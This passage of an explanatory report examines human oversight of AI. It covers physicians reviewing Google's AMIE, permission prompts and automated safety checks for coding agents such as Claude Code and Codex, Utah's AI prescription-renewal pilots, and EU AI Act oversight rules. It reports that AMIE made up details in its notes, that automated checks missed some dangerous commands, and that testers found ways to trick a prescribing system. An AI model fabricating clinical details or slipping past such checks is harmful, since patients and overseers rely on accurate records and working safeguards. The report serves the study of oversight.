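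The 20 reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, and all had supervised other clinicians. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had conducted each interview, and they were told to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. Another 19 physicians then rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

AMIE generally did best. By an automated score, its top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the NPs and PAs and 53.3% for the physicians.

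The reviewers examined AMIE's work critically. They approved 93% of its messages, some after editing, the same share as for the NPs and PAs and higher than the 80% for the physicians. But across all groups they thought about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. Plans were the section they changed most often, typically to add a test or send the patient for more urgent care. They also shortened AMIE's notes, which were much longer than the clinicians', and consistently corrected details it had made up.

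This kind of review took a lot of time. Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study, so a physician could review five cases in the time it takes to conduct three consultations. That would help a busy clinic, but it is hardly enough to let one physician oversee an AI that sees hundreds of patients a day. Reviewers also said in interviews that the work took considerable effort. Saving more time would require faster reviews, and nobody knows how many corrections reviewers would still make at that speed.

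The edits did less good than the reviewers' effort suggests. Independent raters judged that the edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and left them unchanged in quality in 43. The edits did improve its recommendations for follow-up. The raters also judged that reviewers had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. That figure can't be read as the rate of missed errors, because an edit can also be inappropriate if it changes something that was right, and raters and reviewers sometimes disagreed about medicine.

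The same reviewers' edits helped the human clinicians more, improving the diagnosis in 10 of the NPs' and PAs' cases and 12 of the physicians'. Some of the difference may be regression towards the mean, since notes that start out unusually good have more room to get worse. But a reviewer who is less accurate than the person or system under review will also tend to replace right answers with wrong ones. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind AMIE, so this problem is likely to grow.

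The ten improved cases are also relevant to NP supervision. Surveys of supervised nurses did not record how often a physician's review improved a patient's treatment, but here, physicians who actually read the file improved the diagnosis in one case out of six.

Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons. Their study does not replicate existing clinical practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. NPs and physicians don't normally interview patients by typing or withhold their opinion until somebody approves it, and nobody had trained them to. The reviewers had no training for their task either, and some wanted to question the patient directly but couldn't. Training and better software might therefore make the reviews more useful. In other respects the conditions were favourable, because the reviewers knew they were in a study and had no other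 patients waiting. All the authors worked for Google's parent company, which also paid for the research.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

Software developers have more experience approving an AI's actions than almost anyone else. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an AI agent that writes and tests software by running commands on the user's computer. A wrong command can delete files or send private data to strangers, so Claude Code has traditionally stopped to ask permission before running many commands. A developer may get dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day.

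Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. In each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

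The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if something went wrong, so developers at work may well be more careful. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful too. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to the test conditions, and it is what one would expect if repeated approval becomes a habit.

Many developers stop approving commands one at a time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study of how people used Claude Code. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change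 of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble and intervening. That may be sensible if they are watching, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they miss.

Other users keep permission requests on but exempt some commands from them. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Each developer could loosen the checks alone in a few seconds, without a legislature or regulator having to repeal anything.

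Users behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39% of plans. Some must reject a plan because of taste or because they changed their minds, so 39% isn't the rate at which they catch errors. But it suggests that people will read and object when they get fewer requests and each one concerns something they care about.

### What developers put in place of the prompts

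In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In this mode, a separate automated check examines each action, allows those it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as destructive or irreversible. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

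Anthropic ran the automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. A second reviewer is most valuable when it catches what the first misses, but testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, or about 5%. Adding their judgement would therefore have achieved very little. The 5% is below their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, which suggests that the commands most likely to get past the check were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

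All of this comes from a company that sells the product and wants customers to let it run for longer. The programmer Simon Willison, who has no such interest, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that people can't safely approve an action every few steps. But Willison notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, asks for more independent confirmation, and would prefer to run agents where they can't reach anything valuable.

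OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a "sandbox", a restricted area of the computer in which Codex can do routine work without asking. When Codex needs to go outside the sandbox, a user can decide whether to allow it, or a second AI agent can review the request. OpenAI gives much the same reasons as Anthropic. Users who were tired or lacked the expertise approved commands they didn't fully understand. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had also allowed every command that began with "python", and such commands can do almost anything.

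Both companies still check each risky action, but a machine does most of the checking. Anthropic has argued that governments shouldn't require manual approval of every action, because this slows people down without necessarily making them safer. Its own figures support this for routine coding commands. They give weaker support for dropping human approval of a drug or a prison sentence, where decisions are fewer, each matters more, and the reviewer may have information that the machine doesn't. Even for coding, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

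### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that putting a clinician in the loop does not by itself amount to oversight. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The table applies these conditions to the three cases in which people could accept or reject AI output.

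| Reviewers | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in the Pakistani trial | Some, from a general course | Yes, over 12 minutes a case | Yes | Yes, they could ignore the advice |
| Physicians reviewing AMIE | Little, and no training in the task | Yes | Yes | Partly, as they couldn't question the patient directly |
| Developers approving commands | Uneven | Yes in principle, but each request interrupts their work | Yes | Yes, with one click |

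The physicians in Pakistan came close to meeting all four conditions, but wrong advice still made their diagnoses worse, so the conditions may be necessary but don't seem to be enough.

Part of the difficulty is that a clinician can know an AI makes mistakes without knowing where a particular system makes them, and may be unable to learn this by reviewing cases one at a time. Sánchez describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor at the bedside could not have worked out those figures, so the hospital or the developer has to measure them and tell reviewers.

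The list also leaves out the reviewer's skill. A doctor who fully understands the colonoscopy software, has plenty of time and is free to overrule it might still miss an adenoma that the software failed to mark. Sánchez proposes regularly testing clinicians without AI and tracking how often they disagree with it, but nobody has shown that either measure makes patients safer.

Developers who approve a harmful command from an AI usually do so because they have seen fifty harmless requests and expect the next one to be harmless too. They already have the authority to refuse and can do it instantly, so more authority would not help them. By contrast, the clinicians who objected at the telehealth company Done saw what was wrong but had no power to stop it. A rule that requires only a person's approval does not distinguish between these two problems.

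Some experts conclude that the law should require less of individual reviewers. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports law professor Nicholson Price's view that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on each clinician to use every recommendation safely. The Duke commentary likewise recommends that hospitals build oversight into their organisation and technology and depend less on personal vigilance.

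A hospital could borrow Anthropic's method and plant errors routinely. Every month, it could slip a few drafts with known mistakes into each physician's queue, record how many the physician caught, and stop any approved ones from reaching a patient. This would take some work, and physicians might resent it. But a hospital can't tell from a 97% approval rate alone whether a physician reads everything or nothing, and planting errors would let it find out.

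## Utah's AI prescriptions and proposals to license AI as a practitioner

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew a prescription. A physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. If the system does well, physicians will instead review renewals after the pharmacy receives them, and eventually only a sample. Many states put new NPs through a similar transition period, but those states argued about supervision for decades first, whereas Utah wrote all three stages into its first agreement.

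### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a state waives certain rules for a limited time and monitors the result. The office can waive a rule only with the consent of the agency that enforces it, which in medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing. Its first prescribing partner was Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with physicians. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, all the parties signed it in October 2025, for 12 months.

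The division promises not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence when its software authorises a prescription renewal, as long as the company keeps to the terms of the agreement, which doesn't change any statute. The agreement also exempts the software from some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

Another clause protects the physician, employed by Doctronic, whose name appears on each renewal. The division won't discipline that physician for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber, provided that the physician relied on the software and had no direct dealings with the patient or another clinician. The psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca complained that supervising physicians answer for decisions they did not make. Under this clause, the physician doesn't make the decision and hardly answers for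 it to the licensing agency, although patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for clinicians in its pilots as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the clause.

Utah can't waive federal law. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on both a state and a federal agency choosing not to enforce existing rules.

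### The drug list and the path to a renewal

The original list had 192 drugs. Some are mild, such as vitamin D and melatonin, and many treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. A few need more care, including apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can make some patients' heart rhythm more dangerous. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a habit-forming sedative found in some headache tablets. That leaves 190 drugs if it has added none.

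The agreement excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and any change to a patient's treatment. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add more diabetes and weight-loss drugs once the system has proved safe (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The list of permitted drugs is therefore likely to come under pressure to grow, as NPs' prescribing powers did.

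A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets, for example, first proves their identity through an outside verification company and photographs the pill bottle. The software matches the name on the label to the patient and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers meet the software's guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

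The software must pass the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a more recent dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is too complex. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Some of these triggers are more reliable than an NP's duty to refer, because detecting a mismatch between two recorded doses doesn't require clinical judgement. Others, such as complexity, still depend on the software recognising the problem.

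Pharmacists can see that an AI system generated the renewal, and they can refer it to a physician. The agreement thus keeps pharmacist review, the one check before a prescription is filled that remained after NPs were freed from physician supervision. But the physician who handles the referral works for Doctronic and may know the patient only through the software's notes.

Those notes depend heavily on what the patient remembers to mention. In May 2026 the state considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical board, lists better requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

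### Three phases of review

In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, physicians must review and approve every decision before the renewal reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and there is also a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

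Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them, and the state told its medical board the same thing in April 2026. The 10% figure matches the upper end of the sample in phase three. On Fierce Healthcare's account, physicians would review only about 100 of those 1,000 patients' cases.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before it moves on, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but it sets no pass mark. It lets the state end the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

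Utah has since made phase one harder to leave. It now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medications rather than 250 in total, and each group advances separately with the office's approval. The original list sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the groups match those classes, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can move to phase two. States that adopted transition periods for NPs have mostly shortened them later, while Utah has made its requirement stricter, though it did so when the pilot was new and being criticized.

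### The first results

In May 2026, the state published figures for the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

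For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended 720 renewals. Reviewers initially accepted about 655 of these and questioned about 65. A second physician reviewed the questioned cases and thought most were fine, which raised overall agreement to 97%, or about 698 renewals. But rereading only the questioned cases could only raise the agreement rate. If someone had also reread the 655 accepted renewals, they would probably have questioned some of those too.

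The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs high agreement to advance. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a patient's dizziness, a reviewer might have had no way to know about it. Nobody reported planting errors to see whether the reviewers would catch them. The state has started an independent review, which should help with the conflict of interest and perhaps the other problems.

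The American College of Physicians argues in a letter to the medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. That seems right, because a physician and a program can agree when both have overlooked the same thing, and automation bias can also inflate agreement.

Other early evidence is mildly reassuring. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When physicians and the software disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have good evidence of benefits.

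Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals, given how many referrals its physicians had thought unnecessary. The state says it is in no hurry to reduce this excess caution. But a company earns nothing from a patient who gives up after a needless referral, and it will hear about those patients more often than about patients whose drug it should have stopped. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

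### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board wrote to the office asking it to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They said the board had learned of the agreement only once patients could use the system. They argued that every refill calls for a fresh review of the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who don't get one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. Three of the 11 were physician assistants, whose own profession was gaining independence in Utah that year.

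The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still approving every renewal and said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also noted that the board's role was advisory and said in a footnote that the board should have deliberated in a public meeting.

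The state was right that phase one kept a physician in charge of each decision, but that doesn't answer the objection to phases two and three, which are the point of the pilot. It is also awkward that Doctronic, in its proposal, which is part of the agreement, described the pilot as a chance for the medical board to learn and promised to share results with it. Medical societies have usually been able to fight NP independence bill by bill in the legislature. Utah's legislators had already given an office the power to waive rules, so AI prescribing could begin without a vote.

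National physicians' groups took the board's side. John Whyte, who leads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be when somebody notices a worsening illness. Doctronic, however, says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the careful reassessment that the board describes is often missing already, and the AI's questions might be an improvement. Neither side says how often physicians properly reassess patients before renewing a prescription, which one would need to know to settle the matter.

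The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. New clinical proposals now go to that group and to outside clinicians before approval, and the office says independent evaluators will also test them. The board failed to stop the pilot, but its objections seem to have made later approvals harder to get.

The health law professor Michelle Mello, whom Utah lists as an adviser on AI in health care, took a middle position. She said in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis," but she also pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. She told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts had not yet decided whether the company behind such an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.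 Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Utah now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to carry insurance or set aside their own money for claims.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

By October 2026 Utah had approved two more companies to renew prescriptions, Legion Health and August AI. Legion's system handles drugs for stable psychiatric conditions, such as common antidepressants, and must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's sets pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which allows four disagreements, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows nine. Doctronic's early results would have failed the first test at either 91% or 97%.

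Nolla Health's pilot goes further by letting an AI system diagnose acne and start treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The office's published rules for such pilots differ slightly. They require two physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage and describe a monthly audit of at least 10% in the last.

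Nolla's AI can choose only from a few creams and gels that doctors usually try first. It can't treat severe acne or anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. The state accepted fewer supervised cases for a harder task because, within these limits, a wrong choice will rarely do lasting damage.

The rules for these pilots also include a safeguard that NP laws lack. If a patient suffers serious harm, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. When an independent NP harms a patient, the nursing board may discipline that NP, but no state puts all its other NPs back under supervision. Utah's rule makes sense for software because every copy is likely to share the same fault.

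In another pilot, for physical therapy, Expect Fitness can assess people and recommend exercises. The state is also testing whether dental hygienists who use an AI tool to read X-rays can make some diagnoses without a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). In that pilot, the AI partly replaces the supervising dentist, while the hygienist does the supervised work. Two big local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Officials also told the medical board that they had about 40 new proposals to evaluate.

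### How much 250 cases can show

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the system could still have a serious error rate of 1 in 500, because a system with that rate would usually get through 250 renewals without a serious error.

If no serious errors occur in *n* cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. If each case has a chance *p* of a serious error, the chance of none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. The upper end is 1.2% for 250 cases and 3% for 100.

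| Reviewed cases with no serious error | Highest error rate consistent with the record | Serious errors in a million prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (end of Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 30,000 |
| 250 (end of Doctronic's original phase one) | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 500 (end of Nolla's second stage) | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 1,250 (end of Doctronic's original phase two) | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

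The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be far lower or even zero. But the calculation generously assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 250 reviews is consistent with a rate as high as 2.4%, or 24,000 errors in a million. The calculation also assumes that the patients and the software stay the same, although the company will presumably update its system and attract people with more complicated illnesses.

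The arithmetic supports Utah's decision to count each group of drugs separately. Under the original rule, perhaps only ten of the 250 renewals would have been for drugs that prevent clots. Ten renewals without an error can't rule out an error rate as high as 26% (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for numbers this small). With 250 error-free renewals in that group alone, the limit falls to 1.2%.

It also supports sampled review. If Doctronic's system renewed a million prescriptions and physicians carefully read 5% of them, they would read 50,000. If they found no serious errors, the upper limit on the rate of such errors would fall to about 60 in a million. The last phase could therefore eventually provide much better evidence of safety than the first, but only if the physicians read the sample carefully. Any errors would have reached patients by then, and 19 out of 20 would be in renewals that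 nobody had read.

The most important comparison is with physicians. If they make a serious mistake in 2% of renewals, a system that makes one in 1.2% would be an improvement. But an AI system could be safer than a physician on average and still injure many people, because one company's software may handle more renewals than thousands of physicians do.

### Adapting the three NP regimes to AI

Morrell, Shachar and Weiss proposed NP regulation as a model for medical AI in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (2022), three years before Utah signed its agreement. They reasoned that the usual federal checks on medical devices would miss problems after a product went on sale, because patients can't easily judge a diagnosis and, by one FDA estimate, people report only about 0.5% of incidents involving devices. They suggested that a physician who oversaw the AI as if it were a clinician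 might catch more of these problems.

The proposal adapts the rules of one state from each of the three NP regimes to AI. The FDA would decide which set applied to each product. At the independent level, based on full practice in Massachusetts, the AI could act without a physician in any use the FDA had approved. At the collaborative level, based on reduced practice in Arkansas, it would work under a written protocol with a physician, who would decide how much to review and could switch off some of its functions. At the supervisory level, based on restricted practice in Florida, a physician would have to review every decision before it took effect.

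Their example is an AI that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under a collaborative protocol, the physician might review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child. Under a supervisory protocol, the physician would review them all. If the AI saw 600 patients a day and each review took two minutes, reviewing every tenth case would take two hours and reviewing all of them would take 20, which is more than two working days for one physician.

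The supervisory level is therefore much stricter than the NP rule it comes from. Florida required physicians to direct the course of treatment, but an NP there could treat an earache without waiting for a signature. Morrell and colleagues would reserve this level mainly for critical conditions, allow independence only for low-risk products, and reduce oversight as evidence of good performance accumulated.

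The proposed protocols would also fix some of the faults in NP agreements. The overseeing physician would have to work at the practice that uses the AI, specialise in the relevant field and be trained to oversee it. Many of the agreements in Martin and Alexander's survey would have failed this rule because the physician worked elsewhere. Morrell and colleagues suggest that Medicare could enforce the protocols by paying only for work that complied with them. That is a shrewd choice, since Medicare's collaboration rule has outlasted many state laws.

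However, the collaborative level keeps the central weakness of NP agreements. Physicians would set the amount of review themselves and could take their available time into account. A busy physician could write a protocol that required very little review, and a regulator would probably look at it only after a complaint.

### Licensing an AI service

Utah's slides for the medical board describe what might follow the pilots. One idea is "collaborative practice", in which an AI system would work under a physician's oversight, as an NP does in a reduced-practice state. In another, modeled on how physicians are trained, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the system would complete a state-monitored "digital residency", and the licensing division would then oversee it as it does a doctor. Officials presented these ideas as hypotheses and asked the board to help assess them, along with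 alternatives based on clinical trials and on monitoring a system throughout its use.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has drafted a model bill that any state legislature could adopt. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would create a new kind of licensed health care provider, a company that operates clinical AI. A licence would specify how much autonomy the AI had. At the highest level, the AI could diagnose and prescribe without a person reviewing each case, though it couldn't prescribe controlled drugs. Patients would first have to acknowledge that their care did not include "routine human clinical oversight".

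A new company would normally spend two years on a provisional licence. During that time, the state could limit how many patients or which conditions the AI treated, and require physicians to confirm a set number of its decisions. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its AI performed at least as well as people. The table compares these terms with Utah's pilots and the 2022 framework.

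| Safeguard for NPs | Utah's pilots | 2022 framework | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before starting work | State, after clinicians review the plan | FDA | State, with or without FDA clearance |
| Limit on what they may treat | A list of drugs or conditions | Uses the FDA has approved | Scope of the licence |
| Supervised start | Yes, for a set number of cases | Depends on risk and evidence | Two years, with physician review if the state asks for it |
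| Physician involvement | Named prescriber and reviewers | Overseer, except at the independent level | Medical director |
| Controlled drugs | Excluded | No general ban | Excluded |
| Malpractice insurance | Required, or the company's own funds | Left open | Required, with a cap on some damages during the trial period |

The model bill's sponsors say that NPs and physician assistants advanced through supervised practice, measured outcomes and gradual adjustment, and that AI should follow the same "proven" path. States did supervise NPs first and loosen the rules later, but they seldom measured what supervision achieved before they dropped it. The bill calls for better evidence than most NP laws did, so it would improve on the NP precedent if states held companies to that standard.

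Other parts of the bill are looser than anything NPs received. If the state took more than 90 days to decide on a complete application (120 if the research needed an ethics review), the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 more days, once one of its officials swore that it met the minimum requirements. The bill would also exempt some groups from its caps on patient numbers, including people with a physician's referral who lived in a shortage area or had several chronic illnesses. Mistakes are most likely to be serious for patients with several illnesses, who also moved to NPs in the greatest numbers after states dropped supervision.

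The bill's voting rule would probably matter most in the long run, because it would make loosening limits on AI easier than tightening them. Any general rule that materially restricted what licensed AI could do would need approval from a nine-member board of four clinicians, four experts in fields such as technology and ethics, and one member of the public. Approval would take six votes, so any four members could block a restriction. The state would also have to show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy. A rule that widened the AI's scope would not need such a vote. The state could still limit an individual company during its provisional period, and the legislature could change the law.

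The Cicero Institute defends this voting rule as a protection against professions that use safety rules to keep out competitors. The Federal Trade Commission's staff made much the same complaint about physician supervision of NPs, and it has some merit. But AI companies would also have a financial interest, and the voting rule would help them if the governor appointed members who shared their views.

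Critics of AI prescribing in Utah have raised objections that also apply to the bill. Mello warns that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it received at first. An NP's licence rests on the assumption that the person who passed the exam is the person who sees the patients, and a company that replaces its AI model every few months can't give the same assurance. The bill would require companies to keep a record of each version for two years, which would help an investigator after an injury but wouldn't stop a bad update.

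Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees that AI needs something like a licence but draws a different lesson from medical history. He argues, according to TechTarget, that the medical profession adopted common standards to protect patients from practitioners with uneven training. NPs have to pass a national certification exam that their employers and schools don't write. The model bill has no equivalent and lets each state decide what counts as performing as well as a person. A state would also have to accept most companies licensed in another state unless that state's rules were materially less protective, so a company could seek its first licence wherever the benchmark was easiest to meet.

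## Laws that require a person in automated decisions

Utah loosened its rules by promising not to enforce them against a few companies. In most other places, general laws determine what an AI system may do without a person. The European Union has the broadest of these laws, while the American ones described here cover particular health care decisions.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Article 14 sets the rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the article's five paragraphs as of 27 July 2026.

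The first paragraph requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, the purpose of this oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. The builder can put safeguards into the system, specify some for the customer to carry out, or both. The builder of recruitment software, for example, might display the reasons for each low ranking and tell employers to have a recruiter check a share of the rejections.

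Under the fourth paragraph, the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an employer whose software rejects 1,000 applicants must have somebody who can overrule it, but that person doesn't have to approve each rejection. For most systems, the article guarantees a power to intervene, which is much weaker than prior approval. Only its last paragraph is a human-in-the-loop rule in the strict sense, though people often describe the whole article that way.

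That fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If a stadium used such a system to find banned fans, two staff members would have to confirm a match before anyone turned the person away. A recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason for the extra check.

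If each checker missed one false match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 25. But two people who compare the same pair of similar faces, after the same software has flagged them as a match, will often make the same mistake. The second check therefore probably catches fewer false matches than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

The two-person rule also has a large exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies if EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology, so governments can lift the rule where it would matter most. Other parts of the Act still forbid police from using a match alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

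Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an independent explainer, argues that of these, authority is most often missing. An overseer doesn't really have authority if a manager has to review every override as an exception.

It isn't yet clear how a regulator would check any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether overseers are effective. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and a trained person next to it, but finding out whether that person notices when to press it would take something like an experiment with planted errors.

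### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The official reason was that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

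The Omnibus kept the wording of Article 14 but delayed the duty to comply with it until December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model, though public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies more time to qualify for it. States made much the same concession when they exempted nurses already in practice from new degree requirements. The exemption may be less useful for AI, because a developer that keeps updating its system may soon make a change that counts as significant.

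Other amendments could reduce Article 14's reach. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product-safety laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. It may then limit the Act's requirements, including human oversight, for the products those laws cover. The medical-device laws are among those it will consider. The Omnibus forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, so the effect on human oversight will depend largely on what the Commission accepts as equivalent. Machinery has already moved out of the Act's main requirements, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

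The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. A separate rule still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be trained.

The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation. This is sound advice because the new dates are fixed and the duties are mostly intact. But the legislature could postpone the rules again, and companies that don't want to comply have another year or more to argue for a further delay.

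### Article 22 of the GDPR

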